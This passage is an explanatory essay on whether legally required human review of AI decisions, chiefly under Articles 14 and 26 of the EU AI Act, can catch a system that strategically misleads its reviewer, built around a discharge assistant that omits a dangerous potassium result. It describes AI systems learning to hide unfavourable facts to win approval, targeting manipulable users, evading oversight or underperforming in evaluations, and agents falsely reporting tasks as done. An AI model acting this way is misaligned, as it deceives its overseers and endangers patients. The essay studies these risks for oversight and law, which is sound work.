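# Whether Legally Mandated Human Oversight of AI Decisions Can Detect Strategic Misrepresentation

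## What the law requires of human reviewers, and what strategic misrepresentation is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Legislators have begun to require it where a wrong output can deprive someone of a job or a loan, or harm their health. The most prominent example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Such rules depend on a competent person being able to notice when something is wrong with a system's output. That ability is easier to assume for a system that makes ordinary mistakes than for one whose outputs have adapted to the reviewer. No published study appears to have tested whether a professional reviewer with a legal duty can detect a system that misleads without being instructed to, so any answer has to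 draw on legal texts, incident reports, theory and experiments on related problems.

A hospital might use an assistant built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write its own) to read patients' records each morning, write a short summary of each case and recommend who can go home. Software that advises health professionals about particular patients is called clinical decision support. A nurse reads each summary and approves or rejects the recommendation. One patient's latest blood test shows a potassium level of 6.1 millimoles per litre, high enough to endanger the heart. If the assistant misreads the figure as 4.1, a normal value, puts 4.1 in the summary and recommends discharge, that is an honest error. The summary would have contained the same wrong figure whoever was going to read it.

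Now suppose the assistant reads the figure correctly, and would report it correctly if asked, but leaves it out of the summary. It learned to do this because the developers trained it on nurses' approvals, and nurses more often approved summaries that mentioned no unfavourable results. Everything in the summary is true, but the recommendation is as dangerous as before and harder for the nurse to catch. She could have checked a misread figure against the laboratory's report. To catch an omission, she has to notice that a line is missing or go back to the full record, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

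### A test of behaviour

A strategic misrepresentation is an output that departs from what the system's own information supports, in a way that depends on what the reviewer will accept or can check. The summary without the potassium result is an example. An honest error is a wrong output that does not depend on who reviews it or how. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the output with what the system would have produced if it had reason to expect an independent check.

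One line in the assistant's instructions, such as "A pharmacist will compare every summary with the laboratory file," can count as "reason to expect" a check. Because language models often produce different text from the same input, testers can run the same record through the assistant a hundred times with that line and a hundred times without it, then count the summaries that mention the potassium. If the count is 95 with the line and 40 without, the omission depends on the check. If the assistant writes 4.1 for 6.1 equally often in both conditions, that is an honest error.

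Mentioning a pharmacist might make the assistant read more accurately in general, so that honest misreadings become rarer too. This is why the definition refers to the system's own information. Testers also have to ask the assistant for the potassium value directly, without announcing a check, and see whether it gives the right one. A harder case is an assistant that omits bad results whether or not a check is announced, because training has made omission a fixed habit. Such a system is strategic in origin, since it learned the habit only because of what earlier reviewers let through, but on the ward it behaves like one that is honestly wrong. Testers could expose the habit by comparing versions of the assistant that learned from different reviewers, some who had the laboratory file and some who didn't. The nurse can't run any of these comparisons, because she sees only one summary, once.

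An assistant can meet the test without being conscious or intending anything as a person does. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives two examples of check-dependent behaviour in things without minds. Engineers designed the software in certain diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and switch to a low-emission mode while the test lasted. Researchers tested digital organisms for fast replication, and the organisms evolved, without anyone designing them to do so, to replicate fast everywhere except in the test.

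Several definitions in the research literature take the same approach. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) counts a system as deceptive when it regularly produces false beliefs in people to achieve some result other than the truth, and leaves open whether present systems have beliefs or desires. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) requires that the recipient's belief differ from the system's own, that the recipient act reasonably on that belief, and that the action benefit the system. The discharge case fits because the nurse approves in the belief that there is no worrying result, and training rewarded approval. The definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) expressly covers strategic omission and statements that are technically true but misleading.

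Some researchers also require intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something, which excludes false statements made without deceptive intent. This definition suits people who want to build a detector of intent. It is less useful to a hospital, because nobody can yet establish intent reliably and the patient is sent home whether or not the AI meant to deceive. A drawback of the behavioural standard is that it also covers the diesel software, where most people would say that the engineers were the deceivers.

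A reviewer might find evidence of intent in the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had a model manage a share portfolio under pressure to perform, with access to an insider tip. When the model later reported to its manager, its trace sometimes contained a plan to mislead, including the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information". Anyone who read such a trace could quickly conclude that the model meant to mislead. But the trace may not reflect what produced the answer, and Chen, Fang and colleagues are uncertain whether such text amounts to intention. A trace with no plan in it is even weaker evidence about intent, because the assistant could omit the potassium result without writing down why.

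### Hallucination, flattery and tampering

A hallucination is content that a model generates without support in its sources, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. A hallucinated blood test is normally an honest error. Chen, Fang and colleagues propose three observable criteria for calling a false output strategic: it grows more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably changes what the recipient believes and does. An invented reference that happens to please one user does not follow this pattern. The distinction is less clear when training rewards fabrications that people believe. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only on how far they shifted people's beliefs showed substantially more misaligned behaviour. It also reports that their fabrications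 could come from deception as well as hallucination, but an invented statistic looks the same from the outside in both cases.

Flattery of the user, which researchers call sycophancy, also depends on the person receiving it. Flattery that affects only the tone, such as praise for a sensible care plan, misstates nothing about the patient. But if the nurse has written that she needs the bed and the assistant omits the potassium result to agree with her, the flattery has become misrepresentation. Chen, Fang and colleagues class all sycophancy as a form of deception. That seems too broad for the question of oversight, because a reviewer can discount compliments but has no way to account for a result she has never seen.

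Tampering is done by another person, such as someone who hides an instruction in a patient's file telling the assistant to recommend discharge. This is an attack on the system, and the remedy is security. Tampering can also overlap with strategic misrepresentation in practice. An attacker could write an instruction that takes effect only when a check is unlikely, and the nurse would see the same clean summary.

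### How training on approval could produce it

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. If raters cannot see everything relevant, this process can reward falsehoods without anyone knowing.

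*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF mathematically when human raters see only part of what happened. G is the true value of what happened, and G_obs is the value a rater would estimate from the part she can observe, averaging over the possibilities she thinks consistent with it. Standard RLHF treats raters' choices as a guide to G. When raters see only part of events, their choices reflect G_obs instead, so training pushes the system towards whatever makes G_obs high. The overestimation error, max(0, G_obs − G), is the amount by which the estimated value exceeds the true value.

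In the discharge case, suppose a safe discharge is worth 1, an unsafe one −1, and keeping the patient in hospital 0. An honest summary that reports the potassium result and recommends another night scores 0. If the summary instead omits the result and recommends discharge, the nurse has to estimate whether the patient is safe. She believes that nine in ten patients with such a summary are, so her estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The true value is −1, which makes the overestimation error 1.8, but training uses her estimate and therefore favours the omission. If she believed that fewer than half of the patients with no potassium line were safe, her estimate would fall below 0 and training would no longer favour leaving the result out.

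Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened. In these cases, if RLHF produces a system that falls short of the best possible behaviour, that system inflates its apparent performance, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both. They give the example of an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages. The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, but they call this unrealistic.

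Researchers dispute whether ordinary training produces the effect in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the outputs within three or ten minutes. Training barely improved correctness, but the evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs afterwards. The share they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one of the question-answering set-ups and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent in programming. Some wrong answers included invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage.

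Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in that study's code. The training program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough to determine the answer, and the reward model never saw the passage at all. With the passages restored, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent in training and the exploitation of the reward model disappeared. With the newer model but without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they reran only one of the three set-ups and none of the human evaluations, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Their correction still fits the theory fairly well, because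 training could reward only persuasion while the reward model lacked the passage. An assistant is in much the same position when a nurse rates its summaries without opening the record.

Older hospital software that uses a fixed scoring formula could not behave like this. The formula adds points for age, blood pressure and test results, and the same inputs give the same score whoever reads it. The score may be badly wrong, and the designers may have built in a bias, but none of the inputs describes the reviewer. A language-model system may receive a record of earlier approvals, or instructions that mention who will read its text, and it can include or omit almost anything in what it writes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users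 were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest, so an inspector who resembled the other 98 per cent would have found little wrong. Simulated users are very different from nurses, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to treat one reader differently from another.

The wider evidence is still weak. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies and rated the case for strategic deception "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of deception. The studies cover models up to mid-2025, and most took place in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues also doubt whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing patterns elicited by the prompts. If misrepresentation is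 defined by behaviour, that doubt matters less to the person reading the summary. It still matters for prediction, because a pattern elicited by a contrived prompt may never appear on a hospital ward.

### Articles 14 and 26

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the discharge example, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, whose uses the Act subjects to its strictest product requirements, such as credit scoring, recruitment and medical devices. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system,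 specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver a system that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The others are to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

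The Act calls that tendency to over-rely automation bias. Psychologists use the term for accepting an automated recommendation without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. A nurse who has seen two hundred sound recommendations in a row may approve the next one without opening the record, and she will then miss both a misread potassium value and an omitted one. If she overcomes this bias and starts comparing the figures in each summary with the laboratory's, she will find the 4.1 that should have been 6.1. But she will still approve the summary with no potassium line unless she also looks for results that the assistant did not mention.

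Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are deemed disproportionate under Union or national law.

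The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital would have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If it had reason to think the system presented a risk, it would have to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It would also have to keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

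Neither article makes clear whether the overseer is the person who approves each decision or someone who supervises the running system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate and the supervisor to a switch. The nurse is a gate, even if she signs routinely, because no patient goes home until she has signed. A senior clinician who watches the assistant's discharges across the hospital, and can override or stop it, is a switch, because the process runs without her. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 calls for a switch, meaning a person who is prepared and in a position to intervene. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is part of the decision process and is not overseeing it. Paragraph 5 is harder to reconcile with their reading, because the two confirmations it requires are a gate by their definition, though it presents them as an addition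 to ordinary oversight. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles but warn that combining them invites automation bias and conflicts of interest.

Strategic misrepresentation shows up in comparisons across cases, but the nurse approves cases one at a time. A supervisor with access to the laboratory files could notice that abnormal results appear there far more often than in the summaries. Baum and Laux hold that effective oversight requires some ability to assess a case independently of the system being overseen. A nurse who knows a patient only through the assistant's summary lacks that ability, however well trained she is.

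None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I follow on 2 August 2028. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would apply to the discharge assistant if it counted as a medical device. Enforcement of other parts of the Act, including the prohibitions and the transparency rules, began in August 2026. But Articles 14 and 26 have no enforcement record, so what they require when a system misleads its reviewer has to be inferred from their wording.

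## Legal texts: whether the duties cover a system that misleads its reviewer

Article 14 does not mention deception or systems that adapt their output to the person checking it, but it does not exclude such systems either. The maker of the discharge assistant may therefore have to prepare for an omitted potassium result, depending on how broadly one reads general terms such as "unexpected performance" and "effectively overseen". Read narrowly, those terms cover only errors that involve no deception, while a broad reading covers any behaviour of the system that endangers people, including repeatedly misleading the nurse.

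### The narrow reading: honest errors only

Paragraph 4(a) refers to "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which are engineering terms for a machine departing from its normal behaviour. They fit a malfunction, such as an assistant misreading 6.1 as 4.1. But an assistant that has learned to leave out bad results does so routinely, so no single summary looks anomalous beside the others. It is also hard to call the omission a dysfunction when training rewarded it.

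Paragraph 4(b), on automation bias, treats the reviewer as the source of the weakness. A nurse who is reminded that she may trust the output too much still doesn't know which of forty summaries is missing a line, and if she distrusted them all, she would have to read all forty records.

Under paragraph 4(c), the nurse must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". The paragraph does not require those tools to be independent of the system. One such tool might be the assistant's own explanation, for example that the patient can go home because her temperature has been normal for two days. Another might highlight the passages of the record that the summary draws on, which would lead the nurse to the temperature chart but leave the laboratory report unmarked.

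Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, systematically checked which dangers the Act names. They divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, and four raters judged which of these directly address a risk specific to AI. The raters settled on 27, eight of them in Article 14. The researchers then compiled a list of 40 sources of risk from the raters' labels. The entries for Article 14 include automation bias, unsuitable interfaces, overseers who do not understand the system and the lack of a way to stop it. A system that misleads its overseer is not on the list. But all four raters were AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements concern AI risks. Because the researchers kept only labels that they could trace directly to the wording, their method can show only that the Act does not name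 deception, and a general clause could still cover it.

Scholars writing about the purpose of oversight have mostly considered problems other than a system that misleads its reviewer. *Better Together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the Act, identifies three claims in the literature: that people can reduce bias and error, that they can be held accountable where a machine cannot, and that they bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. A reviewer could have all these strengths and still approve the summary that omits the potassium result.

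Compliance advice can even make the problem worse. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for organisations that use language models in hiring. Some of them would help against a misleading system, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers know the danger of relying on scores without checking that the explanations are consistent. Another question is whether a feedback mechanism updates the system with human evaluations that differ from its outputs. This is sensible for honest errors, because the system learns from its mistakes. But if the system can learn what its reviewers accept, the same mechanism may supply the reward for misleading them that Lang and colleagues analysed, at least where recruiters have read only the system's summaries and not the applications.

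*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the assumptions behind paragraph 4 more generally, as they apply to AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. It argues that the paragraph rests on two naive assumptions: that relevant behaviour can be made legible to overseers in real time, and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. Its reasons are mainly the speed and scale at which agents work and the poor understanding of their reasoning. An agent that wrote its reports to suit the overseer would undermine the first assumption even if it worked slowly and on one task at a time.

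### The broad reading: any cause of harm

The first argument for the broad reading is that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 refers to a result. If the assistant can get unsafe discharges approved by leaving out the reasons against them, the nurse's oversight is not effective, whatever caused the omissions.

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whatever their cause, so it covers a withheld result as much as a misread one. The paragraph adds that oversight matters "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements, which makes it partly a backstop for problems that remain after testing. An omission that occurs only when nothing indicates a check is one such problem, because the system may behave perfectly in the tests.

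Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. For a fixed scoring formula, a trained nurse with the power to override the score may be enough. An assistant that chooses what to tell her and has learned from earlier approvals presents a different risk. On the broad reading, its provider would have to offer a further measure, such as a display of abnormal results that comes straight from the laboratory's computer.

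The list in paragraph 4 opens with the words "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so the abilities it lists are means to the effective oversight these general rules require. Some of its terms are also wider than the narrow reading suggests. A tendency to omit unwelcome results is surely one of the "capacities and limitations" that an overseer needs to understand, and most hospitals would find it unexpected. Paragraph 4(d) lets the overseer disregard the output in any particular situation and does not limit her reasons for doing so.

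The broad reading is legally stronger. The EU's Court of Justice considers the context and purpose of legislation as well as its wording, and the narrow reading would let a subordinate list limit the purpose it serves. The narrow reading would also, strangely, require a provider to protect the nurse from a system that misread results but not from one that hid them.

The narrow reading still better describes what the nurse gets. Paragraph 4 gives her understanding, awareness and the power to intervene, but it does not expressly give her a second source of information about the patient. Under the broad reading, the provider is responsible for a design that hides things from her, but she is no better able to notice them.

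Courts would still have to decide how likely deception must be before a provider has to plan for it, because paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could plausibly argue that extra safeguards would be disproportionate because Uuk and colleagues gave the evidence for strategic deception a low rating. An authority could plausibly answer that this provider trained its assistant on nurses' approvals, which makes the risk more specific than the one rated in a general survey.

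The method of testing compliance may matter more than the choice of reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. The discharge assistant would do well on a checklist because the nurse has had training, receives an explanation and can override the recommendation. If authorities accept checklists, the broad reading will therefore change little on the ward. An experiment would expose the problem only if the investigators included summaries with important omissions and checked the nurse's decisions against the full records.

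Even well-designed oversight works only if the hospital implements it. The Act seems to require hospitals to do so, although Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it obliges providers to specify oversight measures without obliging deployers to implement them. Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the instructions for use. Its third paragraph preserves their freedom to organise their own resources for implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, which presupposes that they will implement them. But this freedom also lets the hospital decide how many minutes the nurse has for each patient, so the rota could leave her too little time to compare every summary with the laboratory file, even if the provider tells her to.

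### Evasion of oversight and the draft standard

Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that any standard for Article 14 has to address the risk that agents will evade oversight. It describes two ways a language model could acquire this tendency. Its training text may contain many examples of people, organisations or AI systems avoiding scrutiny, and the model may reproduce the pattern. Or reinforcement learning may have rewarded the model for getting past human or automated graders, either explicitly or because doing so helped with another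 objective.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a system with such training might evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid it. A line telling the assistant to report all abnormal results would therefore not be enough, and they want constraints outside the model. Such constraints are easier to picture for an agent that acts, because engineers can withhold its permission to send emails or delete files. The discharge assistant only writes, so removing permissions will not restore a sentence it left out. An external constraint would have to supply the missing information another way, for instance through a separate program that adds every abnormal laboratory value to the summary.

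Nannini and colleagues regard evasion as "empirically demonstrated", based on a survey of research on agents. Uuk and colleagues are less confident. Nannini and colleagues' legal argument would hold even with less certainty, however, because a provider has to consider foreseeable risks before they have caused harm in its own product.

The drafts of the standard are confidential, so they infer from the text of Article 14 what it would have to address. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was a working draft that had not yet reached public enquiry, when people outside the committee can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish the work in the last quarter of 2026. A separate international document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, went to a ballot in November 2025, but it offers only guidance. According to Nannini and colleagues, its scope assumes a bounded system that presents discrete outputs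 to a human reviewer. This fits the nurse and her summaries better than it fits someone who supervises several agents working together.

Official guidance had not filled the gap by early 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office had published nothing specifically about AI agents, and that the Commission's help desk called its thinking on them "only preliminary". They also quote The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded in a report that the forthcoming standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

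### Other duties in the AI Act

Article 9 may cover deception more directly than Article 14. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them and test the system. Schnitzer and colleagues classed all 18 requirements they found in this article as rules about process, and concluded that the legislators had deliberately left providers to identify particular risks. Under this approach, the article need not name deception to cover it. Researchers have published both theory and experiments on the danger of rewarding an assistant for approvals, so a company that does this would find it difficult to call the risk unforeseeable.

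Unlike the nurse, the provider can test for the behaviour by announcing a check in some runs and not in others. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not require a regulator to approve systems before they reach the market, so a lot depends on whether the provider runs such a test and what it does with the result. The EU's separate rules on medical devices require many devices to have a certificate from an independent body, but an assessor who checks only whether the statements in the summaries are accurate could miss omissions.

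The same difficulty affects Article 15, which requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If accuracy means the share of statements in a summary that are correct, the summary that omits the potassium line scores 100 per cent. The cybersecurity rules concern tampering by third parties, such as corrupting training data, and don't naturally cover a system that has learned to mislead without an attacker.

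One rule in Article 15 comes closer. It requires providers of systems that keep learning after they reach the market to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. This could apply to a discharge assistant that keeps learning from nurses' approvals, although it is uncertain whether a court would call an omitted laboratory result a "biased output". Even if a court did, the rule would not apply to an assistant that had learned to omit results before the hospital bought it and had learned nothing since.

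Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or somebody else. In principle, the prohibition could therefore cover a case in which the assistant misleads a nurse and a patient is harmed as a result.

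The obstacle is the word "purposefully". It would clearly cover a company that designed its software to hide bad results from nurses. It is less clear whether a technique can be purposeful if it emerged from training without anyone at the company knowing. Under the article, the distortion may also be the "objective, or the effect" of the technique, which favours a wider interpretation, but those words describe the distortion and not how the technique came about. An authority would also need evidence that the assistant was using a deceptive technique, and the nurse is poorly placed to provide it.

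### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The most explicit European wording on deception applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission presents the code, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as a voluntary way for developers of these models to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to count as carrying systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Meta has refused to sign.

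The chapter's glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This expressly includes evading oversight to achieve a goal, such as when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The definition does not require proof of conscious intent. It would cover an assistant that regularly led nurses to believe wrongly that there were no worrying results, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

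According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to test their models with methods that minimise both deception by the model during the evaluation and the danger of underestimating what it can do. The glossary lists several ways to make an evaluation sound, including detailed inspection of outputs, reasoning traces that evaluators can read, and techniques to measure or reduce a model's capability to evade oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk and lists the capability to evade human oversight as one source of that risk, but they find little in the code about how developers should mitigate it.

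None of these duties fall on the nurse or the hospital, and they may not cover the discharge assistant's omissions. The assistant's provider probably bought access to a model that another company had developed and tested. If the provider then trained the assistant further on nurses' approvals, it could start omitting information after the model developer had finished its evaluations. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. Misleading summaries on a few wards would be serious for the patients but might not meet that definition.

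The code has a procedure for harm that occurs later. Signatories must make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report serious incidents. If a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to someone's death, the developer must report it to the authorities within ten days of learning of that involvement and include a root cause analysis once the information is available. These reports could reveal a pattern that no nurse could see from one case. But someone would have to link the death to a line missing from a summary, and people may first assume that the nurse did not read the record.

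### Who answers for a missed deception

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a chapter in which Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, examines Article 14. She judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Officials may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the understanding or time to influence, which Fink describes as setting the human up for failure. She argues that people are not particularly good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can listen to those affected by a decision.

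Nannini and colleagues also report her argument that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures he or she could not realistically have prevented, and that organisations may relax other safeguards because a person is now watching. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, goes further, arguing that a regulator who mandates a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect mandating a breach of duty.

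The AI Act places no such duty on the nurse, because Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 binds the hospital. She can still be held responsible through professional discipline, her contract and negligence law, and in each of these a strategic omission by the assistant would leave her worse off than an honest error. She could point to a false figure in the summary if the assistant had misread a result, but after an omission she would have approved a summary that was entirely true, while the result that should have stopped her was in a record she was free to open. The hospital's logs would show her approval, but not necessarily that the assistant would have reported the potassium if it had expected a pharmacist to look.

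Fink's concern is therefore most serious for the failures reviewers are least able to detect. It is not an argument against having reviewers. A court might well refuse to blame a nurse who had three minutes for each patient. The patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and does not require proof of negligence. The patient would still have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the harm.

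### American rules on clinical software

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 14 for clinical decision support. Its best-known reference to human review is in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must use medical information other than images and signals from diagnostic equipment to give health professionals recommendations. It must also let them "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software when making decisions about an individual patient.

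This is a test for classifying products. Software that meets all the conditions falls outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and software that fails may need the agency's clearance before sale. The test does not require anyone to review anything, so a nurse who approves every recommendation unread has not violated it.

The FDA's revised guidance on decision support, issued in January 2026, recommends that developers explain the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in terms the professional can follow. A traditional risk score can largely meet this recommendation because its list of points is the whole calculation. A doctor who disagrees with the blood pressure reading can correct it and recalculate the score on paper.

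When a language model writes the basis for its recommendation, the nurse is reviewing more text from the system she is supposed to check. The discharge assistant might state that the patient has a normal temperature, is eating and can walk unaided. The nurse could confirm each point from the record and still not learn about the potassium. The stated reasons might also have little to do with how the model reached its recommendation. Because they look easy to verify, they may make her less inclined to read further, which later experiments on persuasive citations partly support.

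A misleading basis could persuade the nurse. If the FDA accepted it as sufficient for independent review, it would also help keep the software outside the rules under which the agency might have examined it. The agency could interpret "independently" more strictly and insist that professionals have access to the patient's data by a route the model does not control. This would be an improvement, because a nurse who wanted the laboratory report could then see it. But the statutory test concerns what the software enables her to do, so the software could pass even if she were too busy to check the report.

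California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for health insurance. It applies when insurers and health plans use AI to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

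Unlike the FDA test, this is a duty to review, and it specifies material that does not come from the AI. Suppose an insurer's system recommends refusing a second night in hospital and leaves the potassium result out of its report. A physician who reads the treating doctor's request may find the result there. The protection is weaker if she reads the request and the patient's history only in a summary that the same system prepared. The law requires her to consider the history but does not clearly require her to read it in its original form.

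SB 1120 also guards mainly against wrongful refusals. Its requirement that a physician make the decision applies when care is denied, delayed or modified, so it offers little protection against a system that gets unnecessary or dangerous treatment approved. The law does require insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically and to make the tools available for inspection, so an auditor could compare the digests with the original records across several thousand files.

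### Real human involvement under the GDPR

A related question in European data protection law is when a person has really taken part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, token human involvement is not enough to escape the rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

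The Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scoring in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and lenders use its scores to decide on loans. The agency argued that it only prepared the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature on the refusal does not change this if the score determined the decision in practice.

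By the same reasoning, a nurse's signature might not make a discharge a human decision if the assistant's recommendation almost always determines it. The judgment is useful against routine approval, which the employer's records can reveal, but much less useful against a system that misleads an attentive reviewer. Baum and Laux observe that Article 22 concerns whether a human was present in the chain of decision, while Article 14 requires that the oversight be effective. A loan officer may read the score, study the explanation, reject a fair number of recommendations and have full authority to decide. Her involvement is then real enough for Article 22, even if the explanation left out the one fact that would have changed her mind.

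## Case reports: AI systems that misreported their work, and how they were found out

AI systems have repeatedly given people false accounts of their own work, mostly in tests, and a few of these accounts look strategic. How each one was discovered matters for a law that relies on human reviewers, because a reviewer, such as a nurse who reads AI-written discharge summaries, can use only some of the methods that exposed them.

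### An owner who checked the mailbox

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat access, then let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher, who did not own the agent she was talking to, sent it a made-up password and asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing and twice approved a more drastic step, after which the agent wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

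He could find this out because he had access to the mailbox without going through the agent. The false report may well have been an honest error, since the agent had wiped its local set-up and may have had no sign that the original survived elsewhere. Nobody tested whether it would have reported differently if it had expected the owner to check. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, but they make no claim about intent and did not try to measure how often this happens. They wanted to show that such failures are possible, which requires only one example.

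Another episode in the same experiment is closer to the missing potassium result. A researcher asked an agent to list all the emails it had received in a twelve-hour period, and it listed six. When he asked it to cross-check, it listed 18 and explained the discrepancy. A nurse could similarly ask the discharge assistant whether it had left anything out, and if it answers direct questions truthfully, it would give her the potassium value. But she would have to ask about every patient, including those whose summaries gave her no reason to ask.

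### Tests with a known answer

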